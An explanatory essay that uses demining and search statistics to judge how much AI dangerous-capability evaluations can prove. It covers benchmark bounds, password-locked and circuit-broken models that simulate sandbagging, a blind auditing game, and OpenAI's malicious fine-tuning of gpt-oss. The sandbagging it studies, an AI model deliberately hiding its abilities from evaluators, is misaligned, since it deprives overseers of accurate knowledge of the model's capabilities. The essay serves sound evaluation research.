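If d = 0.5 is too low, deminers can search again. If each pass has a fresh and independent chance of finding what the last one missed, two passes miss a quarter of targets and four miss about 6 per cent. For the field with a 20 per cent prior, four passes that find nothing would lower the probability to 1.5 per cent. Navies use this sort of reasoning. *Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2020) describes maps of residual risk for mine-hunting by underwater drones, with the risk at each point calculated from the detection probability of every look at that point.

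Now suppose that one mined field in twenty contains only mines that the detector cannot sense, and that a single pass exposes the other nineteen kinds of field 90 per cent of the time. After k passes, the share of mined fields that the deminers have missed is

> 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵏ

This comes to 14.5 per cent after one pass, 6.0 per cent after two and 5.1 per cent after three, and it never falls below 5 per cent. With a 20 per cent prior, the chance that the field is mined levels off at about 1.2 per cent. Someone who had tried the detector only on mines it can sense, and who treated the passes as independent, would calculate 0.025 per cent after three passes, which is too low by a factor of fifty. A fourth pass would be a waste of money, but a dog that smells explosives might be worth paying for because it could find mines the detector can't sense.

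The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, went wrong in this way. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches elsewhere that summer and in spring 2010 also failed, including one of a rectangle that oceanographers had recommended as a "95% confidence zone". Stone, Keller and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the failed searches into a map of where the wreck might be (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). Searchers using the map found the wreck in April 2011, after one week of underwater searching, in an area that the listening ships had already covered. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone writes that the ships would very probably have detected working beacons.

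Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that if the searchers had crossed that area off, they would never have found the wreck. Stone's group had given the French investigators two maps, one assuming that the beacons worked and the other that they had failed. Stone now thinks it would have been better to treat beacon failure as another unknown and update it together with the wreck's location.

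In an example with invented numbers, there is a 50 per cent chance that the wreck is in the listening area, a 20 per cent chance that the beacons are dead, and a 90 per cent chance of hearing live beacons if they are in the area. One silent search lowers the chance that the wreck is there from 50 to 22 per cent and raises the chance that the beacons are dead from 20 to 31 per cent. More silent searches can't lower the chance that the wreck is there below about 17 per cent, because each one is also further evidence that the beacons are dead.

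For an AI model, the dead beacon is an ability that prompting never reveals but further training does. A model might have absorbed a laboratory procedure from its training data, yet give only vague summaries of it in response to ten thousand differently worded questions. Further training on a few hundred solved examples might then bring the procedure out. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models many times, sometimes long after release. Nobody knows what share of dangerous capabilities prompting would miss in this way, so nobody can quantify the floor. But an evaluator who has only prompted the model should assume that there is one and that more prompts will not lower it.

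### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-event calculation to AI benchmarks. She works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, and security companies tend to sell the kind of skilled attack that her paper presents favorably. However, her conclusion follows from arithmetic that anyone can check.

The main tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model were the more dangerous kind, divided by its probability if the model were the safer kind. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Multiplying the odds before the search that the model is the more dangerous kind by this ratio gives the new odds.

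Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Suppose the more dangerous of two models produces harmful output on 0.1 per cent of prompts and the safer one on 0.05 per cent. The more dangerous model has a 59 per cent chance of producing no harmful output on any of the 520 prompts, and the safer model has a 77 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would, after seeing a perfect score, lower the probability of the more dangerous one only from 50 to 44 per cent.

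Part of the trouble is that the two rates are so close. But even if the alternative were a model that never produced anything harmful, the ratio would only fall to 0.59. The real problem is that 520 prompts are too few to expect even one failure from a model that fails once in a thousand. Kaur's figures for how often a model would pass without any harmful output show how quickly this gets worse:

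| True rate of harmful output | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

At the top of the table, a clean result is good evidence. When comparing a rate of 1 per cent with one of 0.5 per cent, 520 prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. Kaur stresses this because she thinks critics of safety benchmarks have gone too far. Even one harmful answer in 520 would favour the lower rate, since a model at 1 per cent should have given about five. This reasoning is sensible for a frequent nuisance such as rude replies, but it doesn't help a developer who claims that a model cannot do something, because one real success refutes that claim.

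Kaur calculates the rate of harm below which no feasible benchmark can certify safety. She assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, that a safer model causes the harm half as often as a dangerous one, and that a clean result should at least halve the odds that the model is dangerous. This gives a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm is rarer than that, even 100,000 clean trials will not halve the odds. Kaur does not say that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures for how often it occurs.

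The boundary depends on its assumptions. A developer that could run a million trials would lower it tenfold, and a regulator who wanted the odds cut tenfold instead of halved would raise it to about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur suggests basing the required strength of evidence on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If releasing the dangerous model is a hundred times worse, and the two kinds of model seemed equally likely at first, the developer needs 915 clean trials for a harm with a rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 for one with a rate of 0.01 per cent.

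A clean AdvBench result also has a more basic weakness as evidence of inability, because the model may be able to answer the harmful requests but refuse to. To argue that the model lacks the ability, testers have to deal with the refusals first and then count successes at the task.

### Better searches and larger ones

The same arithmetic applies if each trial is a whole campaign rather than a single prompt, with a skilled attacker working on the model for a week and adjusting each attempt based on the last. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. That single failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts on the benchmark comparing 0.1 with 0.05 per cent.

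A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough, though. Suppose another campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of safe ones, perhaps because the graders count textbook chemistry as help with a weapon. Five failures of this campaign are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first. Kaur concludes that testers should look for searches that separate dangerous models from safe ones, and that running more trials is an inefficient substitute. Her percentages are illustrative, and real ones have to come from trying the search on models whose capabilities are already known.

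Elsewhere in the paper she seems to contradict this. She writes that if the question is whether a model could produce a harmful output under any elicitation procedure at all, a null result barely changes the odds, however many trials are run. Taken literally, that is too strong. If a capable model would succeed once in a thousand attempts, about 3,000 failures are good evidence that this model is not capable in that way. And if a campaign would expose nine in ten capable models and never raise a false alarm, one campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of ten.

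The remark is true when the search had little chance of success even against a capable model, either because successes are too rare for the number of trials or because the method cannot detect the ability. Suppose that for half of all capable models, a campaign has a 90% chance of eliciting the capability, and that the other half would show it only after further training that the testers didn't do. One campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.55, and a hundred more cannot bring the combined factor below 0.5. A search can therefore provide strong evidence that a model lacks any form of the capability the search would probably have found, but almost no evidence about other forms.

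### A test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns the zero-event bound into a formal procedure. The testers first set a safety threshold, which is the success rate they must show the model falls below. They then run n independent trials and count the successes. In this one-sided test, they assume that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and they may reject that assumption only if it would make so few successes unlikely. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, as it is in a safety case.

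If testers allow no successes, they need 299 trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's success rate is below 1 per cent. Acceptable models often fail such a strict test. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the threshold, would still succeed at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. If the testers run 473 trials and allow one success, they get the same protection against a bad model, and the acceptable one passes 92 per cent of the time. Statisticians call a test underpowered if it has too few trials to reach a conclusion that is in fact true. In the extreme case, testers who run only 100 trials cannot pass any model at this threshold and confidence level, however harmless, because a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would have no successes 37 per cent of the time.

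Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found this mistake in several widely cited evaluations. The evaluations reported that a capability was absent, but had too few trials to show this at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims. The models may still have lacked the capabilities.

In their sequential test, testers keep a running likelihood ratio between an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one. Each failure by the model moves the ratio slightly towards absence, and each success moves it a long way back. Testers stop when the ratio crosses a limit fixed in advance. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. The saving comes from larger designs that allow a few successes. The method can't reduce the 299 clean trials needed to exclude a 1 per cent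 rate, because testers who excluded that rate after fewer would be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time for a model at that rate.

Testing many capabilities at once requires a correction. If a model is exactly at the threshold on 20 unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing the model, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64 per cent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two remedies. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities, each test may have only a 0.25 per cent chance of wrongly passing the model, which raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 597. That number then grows slowly, reaching 986 for 1,000 capabilities. The other remedy, due to Simes, is less strict because it considers all the results together.

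*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm, recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. These experiments usually start from the assumption that the model gives no help, so a stricter test makes it harder to declare danger. This is consistent with the opposite advice from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who assume at the start that the capability is present, so that a stricter test makes it harder to declare safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also asks experimenters who find "no significant difference" to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, which again puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety.

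All these corrections need a list of capabilities of known length. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem, which includes estimating how common a species could be if no survey has recorded it. If the number of species M is known, the rule of three becomes ln(M/0.05)/n, which gives nearly the same figures as Bonferroni. The paper also proves that no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone if the list is open-ended. A bound is still possible, but it must use how often the recorded species appeared, and it requires a mild assumption about how common all the species are in total. An evaluator testing for "novel cyberattacks" has an open-ended list and usually no recorded sightings from which to calculate such a bound.

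### Trials that are not independent

The bound of 3/n assumes that the trials are independent, but in practice they rarely are. Test sets often consist of reworded versions of a few dozen templates, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others for the same reason.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated answers. If n prompts come in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly n divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Kaur shows that even a weak correlation can greatly reduce this number. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the success rate from 0.57 per cent to about 2 per cent. She treats the correction as a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

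It can be hard to tell from published results what the trials were. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a more harmful answer than a standard refusal to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases about half of the model's responses were affected. As Kaur points out, the report gives a rate per prompt, but users receive responses, and no one can calculate a rate per response from the published figures.

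Long campaigns make the miscounting worse. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from the beginning, preferably with a different person.

The claim about company networks that opened this comparison with demining has the same weakness. A programmer made fifty attempts at each of ten practice networks and never got in. Repeated attempts at one network mostly test the same defences, so for estimating how many company networks the model could help take over, there were ten trials rather than 500. Counting 500 would give an upper bound of 0.6 per cent. Even if the ten networks had been a random sample of company networks, no successes in ten trials is compatible with the model helping to take over 26 per cent of them.

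### What a rate refers to

Unlike the number of mines in a field, a model's "success rate" depends on how it is measured. Kaur notes that the rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker and the way testers sampled the attempts, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate without changing the model. A better prompt might raise it from 0.1 per cent to 40 per cent.

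Statisticians can calculate an upper bound on how often a model succeeds when testers draw attempts in a certain way. An attacker draws them differently and can concentrate on the one kind of prompt that works. Without an argument connecting the two, a test in which the model never succeeds puts no limit on the attacker's success rate. This is compatible with the view of Barnett and Thiergart, who deny in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish upper bounds on capabilities. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's ICML paper, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, examines when testers can extend results from some tasks to a whole family of them. If the family covers several environments, the number of tests required depends on a statistical measure of how much those environments differ. All these bounds also assume that the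 model behaves in use as it did under test.

Even with the right rate, it can be hard to say how low is low enough. The answer depends largely on whether the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker who gets one correct protocol for growing a dangerous virus among 10,000 wrong ones may not know which to try. But if the attacker wants a working exploit, they can test 10,000 attempts automatically and keep any that work. If each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success, they have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one working exploit.

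To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the rate would have to be about 1 in 95,000 or lower, and testers would need some 284,000 clean trials to show it. For any large number of attempts, testers need about 28 clean trials for each attempt the attacker can make.

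## Trials with planted targets

A search that finds nothing proves more when its probability of detection is higher. People can guess this probability, but to measure it, someone has to hide targets, send in searchers who don't know where the targets are, and count how many they find.

### Blind trials of metal detectors

Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing ran four such trials in 2003 and 2005, two at Oberjettenberg in Germany and two at Benkovac in Croatia. It wanted to know whether a new European standard for testing metal detectors worked in practice. Gaal (2007) explains the method in *Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance*. An operator works along a lane one metre wide and drops a marker wherever the detector seems to indicate a target. Supervisors then measure where the markers are. A marker counts as a detection if it lies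 inside the halo, a circle around the target with a radius of half the width of the target's metal parts plus 10 centimetres. Any other marker is a false alarm.

The first trial, in May 2003, had four lanes about 20 metres long, each with a different soil and 24 to 28 targets. Eight German soldiers who had never cleared mines tried four models of detector after two days of training. In July the organisers used eight 30-metre lanes in Croatia, with three local soils, and buried the same 32 targets at the same depths in every lane. For example, the PMA-2, a small mine with very little metal, lay at 0, 5, 10, 13 and 20 centimetres. The eight operators came from Croatian demining organisations, but only three were still working as deminers.

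Depth matters because a detector's signal weakens very quickly with distance. For a small object directly below a round coil of radius R, at distance d, the signal is proportional to 1/(R² + d²)³. If the search head is 25 centimetres across, an object at 20 centimetres gives about a tenth of the signal that it would give at 10. Gaal therefore plots the probability of detection, p, against depth, using the formula

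> ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × depth

With a negative b, this gives an S-shaped curve that starts near 1 for shallow mines and falls towards 0 for deep ones. Analysts choose the a and b that best fit the hits and misses. With a curve, results at 5 and 13 centimetres help to estimate the probability at 10, but the estimate relies on the assumption that the curve has this shape. The May trial could not produce useful curves because each type of target lay at too few depths.

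Detection rates in May were much lower than many experts had expected. Gaal attributes this partly to the organisers, who had deliberately made the test hard, with some targets deeper than in a typical minefield, to reveal differences between the detectors. He also notes that the soldiers were in a hurry and in no danger, and had to keep switching between detectors they had just learned to use. Gaal argues that there would be many more accidents if deminers did this badly in real minefields. Later trials allowed more time and gave each operator fewer detectors to learn.

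Operators who found more targets also raised more false alarms. They may have dropped markers more readily, but Gaal suspects they were more careful and some of their false alarms were real scraps of metal. One lane had a layer of blast-furnace slag to imitate difficult soil, and the slag turned out to contain metal fragments that sometimes gave a stronger signal than the targets nearby. In the field, a deminer would have had to dig up those fragments. Guelle, Smith and colleagues point out in *Metal detector handbook for humanitarian demining* (2003) that humanitarian deminers generally do not regard scrap as a false alarm, because inspectors often require the ground to be free of metal.

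According to Gaal, the reliability of a search depends on the instrument's own ability, field conditions and the human operator. The instrument sets the upper limit, and the other two generally lower it. Testers estimate this limit by measuring the greatest height above a known target at which the detector still responds. In the 2005 trial, this height varied a great deal, partly between operators and partly between set-ups of the same detector, so even the measured limit depended to some extent on people.

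### How many targets a trial needs

The calculation for a model that never succeeds also applies to a searcher who finds every planted target. Finding all of 59 targets shows a detection rate of at least 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the searcher misses one, the same claim requires 93 targets. Gaal's formula would require 72 targets with no misses, rather than 59, because it is for a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions. Even a searcher who finds 99 per cent of targets has only a 55 per cent chance of finding all 59.

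The 59 targets also have to be the kind the claim is about. Finding 59 shallow anti-tank mines does not show that operators can find a PMA-2 at 13 centimetres, and each lane in Croatia had only one of those. Finding ten out of ten targets at a given depth shows only that the detection rate there is above 74 per cent. More operators can walk the same lane, but their results are not fully independent, since a mine lying at an awkward angle is harder for all of them to find.

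### How to read the scores

A 2007 report on a later Croatian trial surprised deminers because most of the detectors had missed a significant share of the targets, which did not match users' daily experience. Yvinec explains in *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action* that the trial was meant to compare detectors. Most detectors do well in normal conditions, so the designers chose extreme conditions, including great depths, to push each one to its limit. The scores were a fair basis for choosing between detectors, but readers took them as estimates of performance in the field.

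Belgium's Royal Military Academy, where Yvinec works, sent a scientist to supervise another trial in 2009. The hit ratio (the share of targets with a marker inside the halo) ranged from 0.5 in laterite, a reddish tropical soil, to 0.9 in humus. When the analysts doubled the size of the halo, most detectors scored above 0.9, although the detectors themselves had not improved. Yvinec therefore separates the hit ratio, which testers know exactly once they have fixed the halo, from the probability of detection, which they can only estimate.

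Detection rates might rise with a larger halo because it allows for poor aim, or because more stray markers land inside it by luck. Suppose a mine's halo has a radius of 12 centimetres and stray markers fall at random, one per square metre on average. About 4 per cent of halos would contain a stray marker, and doubling the radius would raise this to 17 per cent. For luck alone to raise a detector's detection rate from 0.5 to 0.9 when the radius doubles, there would have to be about twelve stray markers per square metre. Poor aim seems the more likely explanation unless the operators were dropping markers almost everywhere. Poor aim also matters less in a minefield than in a trial, because deminers usually start digging 20 centimetres before the marked spot and might well reach a mine that the trial would have scored as missed.

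The halo produced another odd result in 2009. Some operators had a metal detector combined with a ground-penetrating radar. They switched on the radar only to confirm a signal from the metal detector, and they marked the two readings with chips of different colours. Sometimes the metal detector's chip lay just outside the halo and the radar's chip just inside. This counted as the radar finding a mine that the metal detector had missed, although the operator had used the radar there only because of the metal detector's signal.

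### The ADE 651

A trial also needs places with nothing to find. Jim McCormick sold the ADE 651 as a detector that sensed explosives and drugs at long range and through any obstacle. It was an antenna that swung freely on a handle. The Royal Military Academy tested it in 2010 under conditions meant to favour it, with no time limit and an amount of cannabis the operator had agreed was enough.

One person prepared 66 samples, and a random draw decided whether each contained cannabis or paper. A second person, who did not know the contents, carried the samples to the test area and recorded the operator's verdicts. The operator never met the person who prepared them. In a double-blind test like this, neither the operator nor anyone dealing with the operator knows the right answer, so nobody can give it away by accident.

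The operator found cannabis in 10 of the 26 samples that contained it, and claimed to find it in 14 of the 40 that didn't. The operator therefore gave the all-clear to 62 per cent of the samples with cannabis and 65 per cent of those without. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so an all-clear from the ADE 651 was almost no evidence that a sample was free of cannabis. If every sample had contained cannabis, an operator who always said yes would have had a perfect score. McCormick was convicted of fraud in Britain in 2013, after a trial that included evidence about this test, and went to prison.

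### Models with a locked ability

AI researchers can plant targets too. They train a "password-locked" model to do a task well only when a password appears in the prompt, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. They can use the password to check that the ability is there, then try to bring it out without the password and measure how much they recover. If a locked model scores 20 per cent, the password raises this to 80, and an elicitation method raises it to 65, the method has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden points, or 75 per cent. Password-locked models can stand in for models with an ability that nobody has found the right prompt for, or for models that underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

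Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did the early work on this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They tried to unlock hidden skills such as programming and mathematics by fine-tuning, mostly in models of about 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by today's standards. For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others.

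The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations surpassed that model, but often scored far below their level with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a good solution to reward. An evaluator could face both problems with a model that is better at a dangerous task than any available expert, since nobody could then write a good demonstration.

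In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added a tougher lock called circuit-breaking, which changes the model's internal state as well as its answers when the password is missing. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), Tan, Le and Williams-King applied this lock and three simpler ones to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, producing 48 locked models. Their first method edits the model's internal state at a single layer as it answers. It recovered at least 70 per cent of the hidden ability on school science questions in 28 of the 33 models with simpler locks, and the median recovery was 96 per cent. On the 15 circuit-broken models, the median was about 2 per cent and the method worked on none.

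Tan and colleagues' success rate is therefore 85 per cent without the circuit-broken models and 58 per cent with them. The choice of targets largely determines the score, as with the depth of test mines. Even the 85 per cent is uncertain, because it comes from only 33 results. If those results were independent, they would show a true rate of at least 71 per cent, but they were not fully independent because the locks were on copies of the same three models.

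Their second method stores the model's internal record of having read the password and inserts it when the model answers without one. It fully recovered the hidden capability on every type of lock they tried, including circuit-breaking. But Tan and colleagues prove that the model then performs the same calculation as if the password were in the prompt, so this is closer to using the password than to searching for it. The first method also needs examples of the model answering honestly. Neither result shows how likely an evaluator who doesn't know how to unlock the model is to detect the capability.

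Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They tested several methods that don't use the password on locked versions of two Mistral models, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, not recovery rates. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%.

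| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
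| Niyigaba and colleagues' method | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Their own method retrains only the parts of the model whose links with other parts weaken when the ability is hidden. It was the most consistent method, but the best on only two of the four models. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on the password locks, which is surprising given the 2024 results. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that a model learns little from each multiple-choice answer, which may partly explain the poor result.

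Results also varied between models and between attempts. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed some unmodified models to give wrong answers, then tried to restore their performance. Five solved examples in the prompt raised one model's score from 27 to 73 per cent but lowered another's from 24 to 16. Fine-tuning the first model on four demonstrations gave an average score of 64 per cent over five attempts, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With sixteen demonstrations, the average was 74 and the standard deviation 2. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model once on a few examples and sees little improvement, another attempt might still reveal the capability.

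### A blind trial on AI models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest AI equivalent to the metal-detector trials. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two locked and three harmless. It gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make harmless models look suspicious. A blue team then had to work out which models were locked.

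In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. It suspected all three harmless models, including a copy of a small, familiar model with extra layers that did nothing. It also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two locked models. The rules may have encouraged overconfidence, because the team could win only by giving the locked models a probability of at least 90 per cent.

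The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked demonstration raised Cedar's scores so much that the team changed its mind about that model. The team also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but it lowered its estimate for Oak, the other locked model, and ended with two correct out of five. Oak was locked only on hacking exercises that required tools, and the team ran out of time before it could train on those. Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on them and recovered the ability. Training therefore worked on both locked models, but the blue team caught only one. Gaal describes the same gap between what a method can do and what its users achieve with it. A safety case that cites the method's success rate would overstate what the evaluators had achieved.

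Training also produced false alarms. One harmless model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and Oak gained 35 on the hacking exercises although its password unlocked only 13. Some of these gains must have come from something other than removing a lock, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a model was hiding an ability. It matters less for a claim that a model lacks an ability if the claim covers users who can train the model, because those users would get the same gains.

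Demonstrations of other tasks did not help to open Oak's narrow lock, whereas in the 2024 experiments training on one subject often unlocked others. Evaluators may therefore need a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself, or of something very close to it. Two successes out of two are also weak evidence, because they are compatible with a method that works on only 23 per cent of such models.

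### Whether planted targets resemble real ones

A real mine may have been in the ground for decades, with rusted metal parts and soil inside the casing. According to Gaal, tests with simple metal shapes predict only roughly how a detector will react to mines, and testers should use local soil, local deminers and the mines that people expect to find there. Burying a target also disturbs the soil. Yvinec notes that ground-penetrating radar can detect this disturbance, so a trial may count a mine as found when the radar detected only the disturbed soil.

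A lock on an AI model might leave similar traces. In most of these experiments, researchers added the lock to a finished model by fine-tuning, and earlier work suggests that such changes are often shallow and easy to undo. An elicitation method might therefore be good at undoing recent fine-tuning but much worse at finding abilities that were hard to reach from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models that had the lock from the beginning of their training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but it worked. Tan and colleagues found another sign that locks can be crude. Their second method worked just as well with the internal record of a wrong password in the same format.

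Planted abilities also differ from natural ones in how well developed they are. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the task well when the password was present, so the skill was complete and well practised. A natural hidden ability might be patchy, or spread over several skills that the model has never combined. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that hide them for their own reasons. However, researchers design circuit-breaking to resist elicitation, while an ability that only needs a better prompt has no such protection.

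If planted abilities are usually easier to find than natural ones, failure on them is more informative than success. A method that cannot open a simple password lock is poor support for an inability argument, but one that opens every lock may still miss a natural ability. In the May 2003 trial, by contrast, the targets were harder than those in a typical minefield, so a high score would have been reassuring.

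Gaal's advice about local conditions suggests a better test for AI. A developer could make copies of the model it wants to release, lock a harmless ability of similar difficulty in some of them, and give evaluators both locked and unlocked copies. The evaluators would use their normal methods and amount of time, without knowing which copies were locked. This would test the whole search, including the people, on the model to be released. To show 95 per cent detection, the evaluators would have to find the hidden ability in all of 59 locked copies, and the abilities and locks would have to vary enough for the results to count as independent. By comparison, Taylor and colleagues' blue team had two locked models in its main trial.

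## Worst-case training and the test of gpt-oss

Companies that keep a model on their own servers can stop customers from retraining it, watch for misuse and withdraw it if something goes wrong. They lose all three options once they publish the weights, because anyone can then download the model, change it and keep a copy. A claim that an open-weight model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to hold for every version people could make from it.

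When soil contains too much scrap metal for detectors to be useful, deminers can dig it away to the required depth and search all of it. This is expensive, but it doesn't depend on how well the detector works. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer tries to make the model as dangerous as possible before release and then tests the result. Fine-tuning is less thorough, however. Deminers who have sifted a field to 20 centimetres have seen everything to that depth, whereas a training run tries only one way of making the model dangerous, and someone else may find a more effective one.

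OpenAI used this method before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI applied it to the larger model. Other developers had recently estimated the possible harms of open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are not enough, as one of OpenAI's own tests shows. On long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the human experts.

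### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker would lack expertise more than money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at a rough rental price of two dollars an hour.

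Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version better at biology and another better at hacking. They left out AI that speeds up AI research, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little extra training would not change this.

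OpenAI tested whether either version would reach "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

### Biology

Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to search the web and to answer questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers used o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to insert errors into protocols from the internet and then trained gpt-oss to find them.

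OpenAI compared the result with expert performance on five tests. "Consensus" in the table means the answer that most experts gave, and the 80th percentile is the score that only one expert in five exceeds.

| Test | Experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | above |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two |
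| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

The model beat at least one expert score on three of the five tests, so the case that it was below High depended mostly on the two protocol tests, which are small. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and OpenAI compared models with experts on 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench. With 52 questions, a score of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

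The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on the other tests that Wallace and colleagues ran. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The two models were about equal on average across those four, but SecureBio judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall.

### Hacking

For the hacking version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, with a command line, standard tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack.

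The training made little difference. On the professional exercises, the fine-tuned model's score was within the margin of error of the original model's score. According to OpenAI, it was three percentage points below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

OpenAI ran 30 trials of each network exercise. Thirty failures on one network are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5 per cent per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with twelve attempts would have a 70 per cent chance of getting in. The models failed on all five networks, four of which OpenAI rated as easy, and this is more reassuring than thirty failures on one network.

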